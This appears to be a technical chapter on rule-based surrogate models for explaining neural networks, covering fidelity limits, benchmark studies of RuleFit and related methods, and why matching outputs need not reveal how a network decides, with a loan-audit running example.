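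The Venn-Abers intervals are much narrower than confidence intervals for a leaf's true fidelity, though the two are easy to confuse. If a leaf agrees with the network on 38 of 40 cases, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 99%. Johansson and colleagues had to hold back a third of the training rows for calibration, but an auditor who can query the network can label as many new cases as necessary. With 1,000 cases in a leaf, the Venn-Abers interval is a tenth of a percentage point wide, and the confidence interval is also narrow.

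Venn-Abers prediction needs only a score, so it should also work for a rule ensemble. The lender's three rules can produce six scores, and each could have its own interval. A longer list of rules produces too many scores to treat separately, but the smoothing step can pool applicants with similar scores. The intervals apply only to applicants from the same population as the calibration cases. If the lender starts lending to students, it has to recalibrate the intervals with students' applications.

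## How closely a short list of rules can match a network

Ten rules can copy one network almost perfectly and fail completely on another of the same size, because the two networks compute functions with different shapes. For a few functions, simple arithmetic gives the exact fidelity. The rest require experiments, but most studies that use RuleFit as a surrogate use it to copy random forests, not neural networks.

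### Steps, straight lines and jumps

Suppose a network's score rises in a straight line with a single input, so that $f(x) = x$, and the applicants' values of $x$ lie evenly between 0 and 1. Any weighted sum of rules about $x$ is a staircase, because each rule equals either 0 or 1. With $k$ steps of equal width, the best height for each step is the score at its midpoint. The error within a step then lies evenly between $-1/(2k)$ and $1/(2k)$. Values that lie evenly over a range of width $w$ have a variance of $w^2/12$, so the error has a variance of $1/(12k^2)$ and the scores have a variance of $1/12$. This gives

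$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/(12k^2)}{1/12} = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

| Steps | Rules needed | $R^2$ | Largest error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.96 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.99 | 5% |

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.99, the largest error is a twentieth of the range. If the lender's network adds 4 to the log-odds as debt goes from its lowest to its highest value, the largest error is 0.2. For an applicant at the 20% cut-off, this error changes the predicted risk to 17% or 23%.

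A single linear term reproduces the line exactly and replaces all nine rules. Linear terms replace more rules as the number of inputs grows. If the score is a sum of five straight lines in independent inputs, approximating each line with ten steps takes 45 rules, while five linear terms reproduce the score exactly. Ten rules, two for each input, reach an $R^2$ of only 0.89.

Rules fit jumps better than linear terms do. If the score is 0 below $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it, one rule copies it exactly, whereas the best straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.75. RuleFit includes both rules and linear terms, so it works well for a network that combines slopes with a few jumps. An analyst can fit a purely linear surrogate first to see how much rules could improve the fit. *Faithful to What?* calls the $R^2$ of this surrogate the network's linearity score. For its insurance network the score was 0.92, so rules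 could raise the $R^2$ by at most 0.08.

### Interactions and the worst case

Linear terms stop helping when the effect of one input depends on another. Take $f(x, z) = xz$, where $x$ and $z$ are independent and lie evenly between −½ and ½. Raising $x$ raises the score if $z$ is positive and lowers it by as much if $z$ is negative, so the two effects cancel and linear terms explain nothing. A regular grid with $k$ steps for each input captures a share $1 - 1/k^2$ of each input's variance. Because the variance of the product is the product of the variances,

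$$R^2 = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2.$$

With $k$ steps for each input, such a grid has $k^2$ cells and takes up to $k^2 - 1$ rules. Four steps give an $R^2$ of 0.88 with up to 15 rules, and ten steps give 0.98 with up to 99.

Parity is the worst case. Let the score depend on $m$ independent yes/no inputs, each true half of the time, and let it be 1 if an odd number of them are true and −1 otherwise. A rule with fewer than $m$ conditions leaves at least one input free. Among the cases that satisfy the rule, the free input is true half of the time, and changing it flips the score. The average score in this group is therefore 0, the same as in the whole population. For any weighted sum $g$ of such rules, with or without linear terms and a constant, $E[fg] = 0$ and so

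$$E\big[(f-g)^2\big] = 1 + E[g^2] \ge 1.$$

For the parity of eight inputs, the best choice is $g = 0$, which has an $R^2$ of 0, even if the ensemble has a thousand rules with seven conditions each.

Rules with all $m$ conditions can match the function exactly. One way is to use a rule for each of the $2^{m-1}$ patterns with an odd number of true inputs, give every rule a weight of 2 and set the constant to −1. With eight inputs, this takes 128 rules. Any 15 of them, with the best possible weights, have an $R^2$ of $15/241$, or about 6%.

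Networks trained on ordinary tabular data probably rarely compute anything like the parity of eight inputs, but the example shows that adding queries or rules cannot help if the rules have too few conditions. RuleFit's default settings favour small trees, so most of its rules are short.

### A test with about nine conditions

In a study from November 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into a readable model, using 11 simulations and 67 public data sets. Each forest had 500 trees. RuleFit grew 500 trees of its own on the forest's predictions, and its final model could have at most about nine decisions. Each condition in a rule and each linear term counted as one decision. The lender's three rules, which contain five conditions, would fit within this limit.

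RuleFit and a method called inTrees ranked worst in $R^2$ on the regression problems, both simulated and real. In the simulations, their $R^2$ was sometimes negative, which is worse than always predicting the average. RuleFit did much better at predicting classes on the public data sets. Only six of the 12 methods could handle classification, and Mairhöfer and colleagues added an ordinary decision tree for reference. Among these seven, RuleFit ranked second on the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. But it came last in the three classification simulations, two of which required telling ten digits apart from 200 training rows.

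These rankings leave out the cases in which RuleFit failed. It ran for more than 24 hours on two data sets with over 500,000 rows each, and it produced no result for two of the classification data sets.

Mairhöfer and colleagues calculated $R^2$ and F1 from the observed outcomes, so both measure accuracy here. They measured agreement with the forest separately. SLIM, which fits linear models inside a tree, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees agreed most with the forest on average, followed by two kinds of single tree, and RuleFit was not among the top three.

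How they limited the number of terms may explain part of the gap between regression and classification. They raised RuleFit's lasso penalty until few enough terms were left, then made predictions with the weights this strong penalty had shrunk. A surrogate that has the right pattern but halves every effect has an $R^2$ of 0.75 with the forest. It may still assign most cases to the right class, because the class depends only on which side of a threshold a prediction falls. Refitting the selected terms without the penalty would probably have improved the regression results.

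RuleFit's best result came on an XOR task. Each case had 20 yes/no inputs, exactly ten of them true, and the outcome depended on whether exactly one of the first two was true. With 100 training rows, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions better than any other method, but it used different variables from the forest. Some difference was unavoidable, because a tree taken from the forest used most of the 18 irrelevant inputs, more than a model with nine conditions can include. However, inTrees and another method, ART, used only the two relevant inputs and matched the forest's predictions almost as well.

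The comparison also included the simulation from Friedman and Popescu's paper, in which eight of 100 inputs matter. Their model had 351 terms. When limited to about nine decisions, RuleFit still avoided all 92 irrelevant inputs but typically used only five of the eight relevant ones. Node harvest found seven and came closest to the forest's predictions, but it did not have to meet the same limit, and its models had up to 103 components in the regression simulations.

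### What a larger budget changes

Bonasera and Carrizosa got better results from RuleFit with looser limits. On 22 regression data sets, they extracted up to 15 rules, with up to three conditions each, from forests of 500 shallow trees. RuleFit kept ten rules on average. With outcomes scaled to a variance of 1, its mean squared difference from the forest was 0.047, so its predictions typically differed from the forest's by about a fifth of the outcome's standard deviation. Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method did equally well, while node harvest (0.065) and SIRUS (0.092) did worse. If the forest's predictions had a variance of 0.5, a mean squared difference of 0.047 would correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.91.

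They also tried very short lists, with at most four rules of two conditions each, on 14 data sets with two classes. RuleFit assigned 9.7% of cases to a different class than the forest did. SIRUS did so for 5.4%, but each of its rules also gives a prediction for cases that do not meet the conditions, so each amounts to two rules.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Fifteen rules with three conditions each can hold 45 conditions, five times the nine that Mairhöfer and colleagues allowed. The forests and the competing methods also differed. Neither study shows how agreement changes as a list grows from nine conditions to 45, which an analyst would want to know when choosing a length.

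Both studies used forests, whose predictions are averages of many step functions. A rule ensemble also consists of steps, so it may match a forest better than a smooth network. But the linear terms may capture a network's slopes more easily than a forest's many small steps. Liu and Yang had a language model write surrogates for their clinical models. These surrogates fitted the neural networks worst, although Liu and Yang had expected tree models to be the hardest to describe. This is some evidence that results from forests overstate how closely rules can match networks, but the surrogates did not come from RuleFit.

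### Trees with a straight line in each leaf

SLIM is a model-based tree, which divides the applicants into groups like an ordinary decision tree but fits a linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. Suppose more debt raises the risk only for applicants with two or more missed payments. A model-based tree can describe this exactly with one split and two lines. RuleFit can add a line for debt, but that line applies to every applicant. To limit the effect of debt to one group, RuleFit has to approximate the line in steps, using several rules such as "two or more missed payments, and debt above 30% of income", each with a different debt threshold.

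*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared SLIM with three older algorithms, MOB, CTree and GUIDE. To choose a split, SLIM tries every input and every threshold, fits a linear model on each side and keeps the split with the smallest total error. This can be slow, and it favours inputs with many possible thresholds. The other three use a statistical test to choose the input, then look for a threshold. GUIDE, for example, checks whether the linear model's errors tend to be positive for some values of an input and negative for others.

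Ideally, the tree's splits capture all the interactions, so each leaf needs only a simple sum of effects. In practice, the balance between agreement and tree size depends on when the algorithm stops splitting. According to Mairhöfer and colleagues, Herbinger and colleagues found that SLIM and GUIDE were much more sensitive to the settings that control stopping than MOB and CTree were.

SLIM did well against forests partly because Mairhöfer and colleagues measured its complexity by counting its splits but not the coefficients in its leaves, whereas every linear term counted toward RuleFit's complexity limit. With 13 inputs, a SLIM tree with five leaves can contain 70 coefficients, including the constants. A reader needs only one leaf for each applicant, but must still check up to 14 numbers. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend a plain linear surrogate when it agrees with the forest about as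 well, because its coefficients are the same for everybody. The linear surrogate was among the three closest methods on half of the regression data sets.

### Evidence from neural networks

Few published studies fit RuleFit itself to a neural network and report how closely the two agree. The nearest evidence comes from Craven and Shavlik's trees and from the rules that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues fitted to the network's outputs alone. Based on those results, a few dozen rules would probably agree with a network on about 85% to 95% of cases in an ordinary table with two classes, but agreement can be far lower on tasks such as XOR.

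According to *CGXplain* (2023), earlier rule surrogates for deep networks agreed closely with the originals but often contained thousands of rules, too many to make the network's behaviour clear. *CGXplain* uses linear programming to find a rule set of limited size, and it improved fidelity by one to two percentage points over earlier methods. Lal and Mithal's long rule lists match the network exactly when used in full, but they found that the first few rules capture most of the fidelity.

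For scores, Liu and Yang's surrogates for networks reached an $R^2$ of about 0.94, but with more than a hundred terms.

*NeuroRule* (2026) used an evolutionary search to fit rule sets to networks trained on three clinical data sets. In most cases, the rule sets' accuracy levelled off slightly below the network's. The paper attributes this to the rule sets being more concise and unable to capture all the detail in the training data. On patients unlike those in the training data, the rule sets predicted outcomes better than the networks did. *NeuroRule* takes this to mean that the rules had captured the underlying principles. But it also means that the rules depart from the networks on those patients, which is a concern for an auditor.

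*TT-Sparse* (2026) compared several rule learners with TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data, all trained on real outcomes rather than TabM's outputs. On data about reoffending, RuleFit scored 0.727 and TabM 0.731. On data about types of forest cover, they scored 0.847 and 0.980, although the RuleFit models were roughly similar in size on both data sets. The larger gap suggests that TabM had learned patterns that a rule list of that size could not express or that RuleFit could not find. The nearly equal scores on reoffending are only weak evidence of fidelity, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. RuleFit might also do better if trained on TabM's outputs.

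A direct test would require few resources. One could fit RuleFit to networks trained on several dozen public tabular datasets and measure how agreement with the networks changes with the number of terms. A comparison with model-based trees would be fair if they were allowed the same number of terms, counting every coefficient.

### Pixels, words and clicks

Conditions on columns such as income and debt are readable because each column is meaningful on its own, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. If an object in a photograph shifts slightly, it covers different pixels, and a rule such as "pixel 340 is brighter than 0.5" may stop holding even though the picture shows the same thing. Explanations of image models therefore often use patches of similar pixels.

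Data on words and online behaviour cause another problem, because each word or action is absent from almost every case. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, cite a Facebook data set in which users had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages. A rule that requires a user to have liked the average page therefore applies to only 0.3% of users (its support), and a short list of such rules leaves most users uncovered.

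Ramon and colleagues group the original inputs into "metafeatures" and write the rules in terms of those. Their method starts with a table of which pages each person liked, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One of these gives the strength of each page's link to each group. The method assigns each page to its most strongly linked group, and a metafeature is the share of a person's likes that fall into one group. A condition might be "more than 10% of likes are for pages about machine learning".

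They tested the idea on nine data sets with between 1,682 and 190,991 inputs, using decision trees with at most 32 leaves as surrogates. The model they copied was a logistic regression with thousands of weights, so the results show how well rules cope with sparse inputs, not with neural networks. The table gives results for five of the data sets, along with the approximate fidelity of a surrogate that always predicts the larger class:

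| Task | Always the larger class | Original inputs | Metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr: is a picture popular? | 63% | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Dating site: user's gender | 55% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Facebook: user's gender | 68% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Tweets about airlines: positive? | 84% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| News posts: about atheism? | 96% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

On Flickr, rules over the original inputs were practically useless. Metafeatures improved fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, and the average gain over all nine was six points. Categories made by people did less well. On one task, film genres gave a fidelity of 71.5%, compared with 75.5% for the original inputs and 78.9% for automatic metafeatures.

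These lists are short only if the reader treats each metafeature, a group of inputs, as a single idea. The Flickr surrogate used 30 metafeatures for 190,991 inputs, so one condition refers to more than 6,000 inputs on average. People usually name a group after its strongest members, and the name may not fit the rest. Ramon and colleagues assumed that the groups were meaningful and did not test this with readers. An auditor who relies on such rules should check which inputs each group contains, since a group labelled "sports" might mostly separate men from women.

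### Rules for features inside a network

The network's own hidden layers are another source of derived features. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a network on tabular data and then add a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a hidden layer's values from a limited number of active units. Ideally, each unit, or feature, represents one recognizable pattern. Elhadri and colleagues then retrain the last layer so that the prediction is a weighted sum of these features.

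Each feature is described by a rule chosen to cover many of the training cases that activate the feature most strongly, and no other cases. In census data about income, for example, one feature has the description "capital gain above 34,569". The rules have 2.4 conditions on average and never more than three. On seven data sets, the model's F1 score was close to or slightly above that of the original network.

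The score, however, was measured with the features themselves, which the rules describe only partly. The rule for one income feature, "female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week", covers 236 of the 978 cases that strongly activate the feature, or 24%. The other listed rules for this data set cover between 33% and 82%. Some features have no rule but still affect predictions. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but do not report how well the model would predict if the rules replaced the features.

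A single decision can also involve many features. On a German credit data set, 19 features were active for the average applicant. With 2.9 conditions per rule, explaining one decision would take about 55 conditions, far more than the budget in the forest study. On the forest cover data, an average of 115 features were active.

### Rules for attention in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a rule about individual tokens in a long text would rarely apply twice. Researchers have therefore tried to describe small parts of these models with rules. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. (Dan Friedman, the first author, is not the Jerome Friedman who designed RuleFit.)

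They studied attention heads, components that mix information from earlier tokens into the current position. With sparse autoencoders, they broke each head's output into features. If $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $i$, and $v_i$ is how strongly the content there promotes the feature, then the feature's activation is roughly

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i\Big).$$

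A pair of tokens activates the feature if the current token attends strongly to the earlier one and the earlier one has a positive $v_i$. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" has appeared earlier in the text. Friedman and colleagues call this kind of rule a skip-gram rule. They read candidate pairs from the model's weights, rank up to 10,000 for each feature, and predict that the feature is active if any selected pair occurs.

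About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less well. But the test was easier than ordinary text would be. It compared the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly with 100 random passages that did not activate it at all, so half of the cases were positive. If a set of rules detects 90% of active cases and wrongly fires on 5% of inactive ones, 95% of its positive predictions are right in a balanced test, but only 15% are right in ordinary text where the feature is active 1% of the time.

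Skip-gram rules also miss cases in which a token suppresses a feature. The shares of attention add up to 1, so a token that attracts attention without promoting the feature leaves less for the tokens that promote it. One feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address, but responds less if the text contains "twitter". More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule of this kind. When Friedman and colleagues added such distracting tokens to the start of a text, the average activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few features that depend on counts, including one that grows stronger as "games" appears more often.

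A rule ensemble could express both patterns by giving the distracting tokens negative weights and setting thresholds on the counts, but the list would be longer. And 100 rules describe only one feature of one head. Friedman and colleagues leave open how to combine these descriptions across heads and layers, and how to include the feed-forward layers between them, so their rules are not yet a surrogate for even this small language model.

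## Whether matching outputs show how the network decides

Suppose a short list of rules makes the same decision as the lender's network for 97% of applicants. The lender may then want to tell a refused customer that the network turned them down because they met the conditions in a rule. The argument behind this is:

1. The surrogate agrees with the network on the data.
2. The surrogate follows these rules.
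3. So the network follows these rules.

Matching outputs do not prove that a network decides by the rules in a list, because a list with quite different rules might match the network too. To conclude that it does, analysts must assume that no different set of rules matches equally well. Strictly, they must also assume that the network works by some list of this kind, which a network with smooth curves does not. They can test only the first assumption, and it was false in some experiments.

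In the strong sense, a network follows a set of rules only if it carries out the same steps internally, and outputs alone cannot establish this. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without. At a fixed delay after the input, both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that record only those outputs can distinguish them. Recording a single unit in the middle distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Trained networks differ in similar ways. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

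The weaker sense, internal fidelity as defined earlier, requires only that the network rely on the same inputs and interactions as the rules. Whether it does depends only on the function the network computes. If changing only an applicant's age never changes the output, the network does not rely on age, whatever its hidden units do. A surrogate that matched the network on every possible input would therefore have perfect internal fidelity. One that matches it only on past applicants may not, because past applicants seldom differ from one another in just one input.

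### A rule about the wrong input

Suppose the network refuses everyone with less than two years in their current job and approves everyone else. Younger applicants tend to have started their jobs recently, so the 10,000 past applicants divide like this:

| | Under 27 | 27 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two years in the job | 1,750 | 250 |
| Two years or more | 250 | 7,750 |

A rule based only on age can closely match a network that never uses age. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse applicants under 27" makes the same decision as the network for 9,500 of 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. Its kappa is 0.84, so a lopsided refusal rate does not explain the agreement.

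The auditor can expose the error by rerunning both models on each applicant with the age moved across 27 and the job tenure unchanged. The network's 10,000 decisions all stay the same, but the surrogate's all change. The surrogate now matches the network only on the 500 applicants where the two differed before, so its fidelity falls from 95% to 5%.

An auditor who has only a fixed file of scored cases can still check those 500 people, for whom the age and tenure conditions give different predictions. The network's output matches the tenure condition for all of them. If the two conditions coincided for everybody in the file, the file would contain no evidence about which one the network uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses this extreme case to prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still rely on the wrong input. In the proof, two inputs are always equal,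 and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other.

### Three rule sets for one model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested the missing premise on real data about roughly 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 inputs a model should and should not use. The students found race and gender the most objectionable, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates the most appropriate. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a "black box" that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It was itself a set of rules, so they knew exactly which inputs it used.

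They fitted three more rule sets to its predictions and measured fidelity on held-out cases:

| Rule set | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | left out | left out | 97.3% |
| Second | included | included | 98.9% |
| Third | left out | included | 98.2% |

The third set agrees with the model on 98.2% of cases, even though it omits race and gender, the two objectionable inputs the model used, and includes jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. An honest analyst might choose the second set, since the three are not exactly equal. That set would reveal the use of race and gender, but it would also wrongly imply that the model used jail terms and missed court dates.

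The differences affected whether people trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 students either the model or one of the rule sets, with about ten students seeing each, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the third rule set. All 41 students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

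It is possible to estimate in advance how much fidelity an analyst loses by leaving an input out. Suppose the lender's network uses age, and the best unrestricted rule list disagrees with it on a share $e$ of applicants. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the disagreement between the network and the best model of any complexity that cannot use age. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the fidelity that rules lose when they describe this second model and may not mention age either. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof implies that some rule list without age disagrees with the network on at most

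$$e + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

With values of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, this is 4.5%. $\epsilon_R$ matters most, and it is small whenever the other inputs nearly determine age. A lender can hide its use of age most easily when its data contain good substitutes for age.

### How RuleFit chooses between correlated inputs

A surrogate can substitute one input for another without anyone intending it. Friedman and Popescu note that an input that the true function does not depend on can still help prediction if it is highly correlated with an important input missing from the ensemble. If a network relied on job tenure, and tenure was highly correlated with age, an auditor whose data lacked tenure would repeatedly find a rule about age.

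When both inputs are in the file, the lasso determines which one the surrogate uses. If two candidate rules hold for exactly the same applicants, weights of 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4 give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the lasso criterion doesn't favor either rule. If the rules overlap without being identical, the one with the largest covariance with the network's scores enters the list first as the analyst lowers $\lambda$ from a high value.

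Noise-free labels help in simple cases. In the example with age and tenure, the lasso never gives the age rule any weight if "less than two years in the job" is among the candidates. But this can fail when the network combines several inputs. Suppose the network adds 1 to the log-odds for each of three problems (missed payments, high debt and low income), and each problem affects half of the applicants, independently of the others. The file also contains a credit bureau's warning flag, which marks anyone with at least two of the problems, but the network ignores it.

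The flag alone explains 75% of the variance in the network's scores. The best single input that the network uses explains 33%, and the best two together explain 67%. The lasso therefore picks the flag first and adds nothing else until $\lambda$ falls to a third of the value at which the flag entered. Three rules would copy this network exactly, but the best list of one or two rules includes the flag, which the network does not use. A preference for short lists can thus favour an input that summarizes others over the inputs the network uses.

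There is a similar mismatch in the forest study by Mairhöfer and colleagues. RuleFit came closest to a forest's predictions on an XOR task but used different variables than the forest did.

### Interactions that the network does not have

Correlated inputs can also produce false interactions. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate ensemble can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true function. Suppose the network's score rises with the square of an applicant's debt, and monthly repayments are nearly proportional to debt. Debt times repayments is then nearly proportional to debt squared, so rules that combine the two inputs can fit the score about as well as rules on debt alone. A reader would conclude that debt raises the score more when repayments are high, although the network does not use repayments.

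Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to change how the algorithm chooses splits in the trees. If an input already appears higher on the same branch, the algorithm multiplies the improvement from splitting on it again by a factor $\kappa$ greater than 1. With $\kappa = 1.2$, a second split on debt that improves the fit by 10 counts as 12, so the algorithm chooses it over a split on repayments that improves the fit by 11. They recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not make predictions worse. This makes correlated inputs less likely to appear together in one rule, but each can still appear in the list in separate rules.

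A rule with two inputs does not even prove that the ensemble as a whole has an interaction, because other rules may cancel it. Friedman and Popescu therefore measure interactions from the complete model. Let $F_j(x_j)$ be the average output when every applicant's input $j$ takes the value $x_j$, and let $F_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ be the same for two inputs at once, with the overall mean subtracted from each. The strength of the interaction is

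$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}.$$

The interaction measure is 0 if the two inputs' effects add up. It is 1 for the product $xz$ of two independent inputs centred on zero, where neither input has a separate effect. The calculation needs only outputs for applicants with altered inputs, so an auditor with query access can run it on the network as well as on the surrogate. If the value is large for the surrogate but near zero for the network, the surrogate's interaction is false.

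### Copies that agree with the network and differ from one another

The designers of the bail experiment chose its model and surrogates to make a point. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* looked for disagreement among copies that were not designed to mislead. The experiments started with one copy of each network, fitted to the network's outputs on census data. They then produced 5,000 variants of the copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units.

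With one of the two copying methods, fidelity stayed above 0.91 on all three prediction tasks. The disagreement between a variant and the original copy varied widely by task. It was up to 10% for predicting income, 4% to 5% for employment, and close to zero for whether a person had moved house.

The paper also reports the share of people for whom at least one variant disagrees with the copy, which ranged from 20% to 100%. This share can be high even when each variant rarely disagrees. If each of 5,000 variants had an independent 0.1% chance of giving a person a different answer, at least one would do so for 99.3% of people. The disagreement rate of single variants is more useful to an auditor, who will normally read just one surrogate.

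These copies show that high fidelity does not single out one function. But they are neural networks rather than rule lists, and all were made by perturbing one copy rather than by fitting each separately. Equally faithful rule lists could differ from one another more or less than these copies do, because a short list has far fewer ways to vary but also fits less closely.

### The 2023 study of simplified models and what followed

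Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have found the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to close brackets in the right order. The training strings had 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The researchers then simplified the part of the network that controls which earlier bracket it attends to, for example by keeping only a few dimensions of that part's internal values.

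With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases, as long as the arrangement of brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Another simplification, which made the network look at a single earlier position, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who had studied only the simplified models would therefore have underestimated how well the network handles new arrangements and overestimated how well it handles deeper nesting.

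Friedman and colleagues also found such gaps in a larger model that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were smaller where many local clues contributed to a prediction. Their simplified models kept most of the original network, whereas a rule surrogate replaces all of it and so could diverge from it even more on new inputs.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that looking inside a network often does not solve the problem. In its experiments, several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. Sometimes there are too few observations to rule out wrong explanations, as with the rule about age, and restricting the permitted explanations helps. At other times, the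 network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and more targeted interventions help.

Training for sparsity can lead a replacement to use a different method from the original network's, even when their outputs match. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a layer that returns the absolute value of each input, and trained a sparse replacement to match its outputs. When one input pattern made up 5% of the data, the replacement learned a unit that detected the pattern and produced its answer directly, although the original layer treats that pattern like any other. The shortcut appeared only when the pattern was repeated and training also rewarded few active units. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related effect in a toy model with yes/no values, where sparsity penalties encouraged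 a replacement to rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same behaviour.

Olah's remedy was to train the replacement to match the layer's slopes (how much each output changes when an input changes slightly) as well as its outputs. This basically removed the shortcut, though he describes the work as very preliminary. A rule has no useful slope because it is flat everywhere except at its thresholds, but an analyst can get a similar effect by adding altered applicants to the data before fitting the rules. If the lender adds a second copy of all 10,000 applicants, with each age moved across the 27-year line and tenure unchanged, the age rule's fidelity drops from 95% to 50%, while the tenure rule still matches the network every time.

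### When behaviour is enough

An auditor might reply that how the network decides doesn't matter, because an audit concerns the network's effects on people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is similarly pragmatic. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a chosen set of questions about a system, and judges it by how well it supports prediction and control.

The reply holds for questions about decisions on people like those in the test data. If the lender wants to know how many of next month's applicants the network will refuse, the age rule gives a good estimate. Among the past applicants, the rule and the network each refuse exactly 2,000 people, even though the rule uses a different input from the network.

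A rule based on age can match the network's outputs even though the network does not use age. Such a rule can mislead applicants about what to change. A 26-year-old with one year in the job might read it and reapply after their next birthday, but the network would refuse them again. The match also depends on the correlation between age and time in the job, which would change if the lender began to advertise to people in their forties who had just changed careers. This is one way that shifted data reduces fidelity.

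A surrogate can be misleading even about some aspects of the network's behaviour. The network refuses 87.5% of applicants under 27 and 3% of the others, although it does not use age. The surrogate refuses all applicants under 27 and none of the others. It correctly shows that younger applicants fare worse, but it exaggerates the gap and misidentifies its cause.

The analyst should therefore choose test cases according to the questions the explanation must answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, proposes testing an interpretation on shifted data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For example, the analyst could change applicants' ages and leave their tenure the same. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that an explanation can pass such a test without describing the mechanism. Among 270 small models, simple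 attention patterns indicated how a model would treat unfamiliar inputs, even when the model did not straightforwardly use those patterns to compute its answer.

### Comparing which inputs matter

Bonasera and Carrizosa describe internal fidelity as notably hard to assess. The usual way to compare importance rankings is with a rank correlation such as Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the network's ranking of the lender's inputs is debt, missed payments, income, tenure and age, and the surrogate's ranking differs only in putting age before tenure. The rankings agree on nine of ten pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.8, which is high even though the surrogate swaps the two inputs an auditor may care about most.

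Comparing the effect of each input directly is more informative. The auditor can shuffle one input's values among the applicants, leave the other inputs unchanged and count how many decisions change. In the earlier example, shuffling tenure changes about 32% of the network's decisions and none of the surrogate's. Shuffling age does the reverse. The auditor must apply the same procedure to both models, because an importance score based on how often a training algorithm chose an input can itself favour correlated inputs.

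### Refitting on new samples

The premise that no other list agrees equally well makes a prediction that is easy to check. If it is true, fitting the surrogate again on new applicants should give roughly the same rules. Bénard and colleagues measure the overlap between two lists $P$ and $P'$ as

$$S = \frac{2\,|P \cap P'|}{|P| + |P'|}.$$

Two lists of ten rules each, with four in common, have a stability of 0.4. If their fidelity is equally high, either at least one misstates part of what the network does, or they describe the same behaviour in different words.

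The measure can make harmless differences look serious. *SIRUS* proves that when inputs are continuous, ordinary tree-based methods produce lists from two independent samples that share no rules. One list might use "income below 30,012" and the other "income below 30,047". An analyst should therefore restrict the thresholds to deciles, as SIRUS does, before comparing lists. Real differences remain even then. When predicting outcomes rather than copying a network, SIRUS produced 22 rules with a stability of 0.66 on German credit data and 16 rules with a stability of 0.83 on one heart disease data set.

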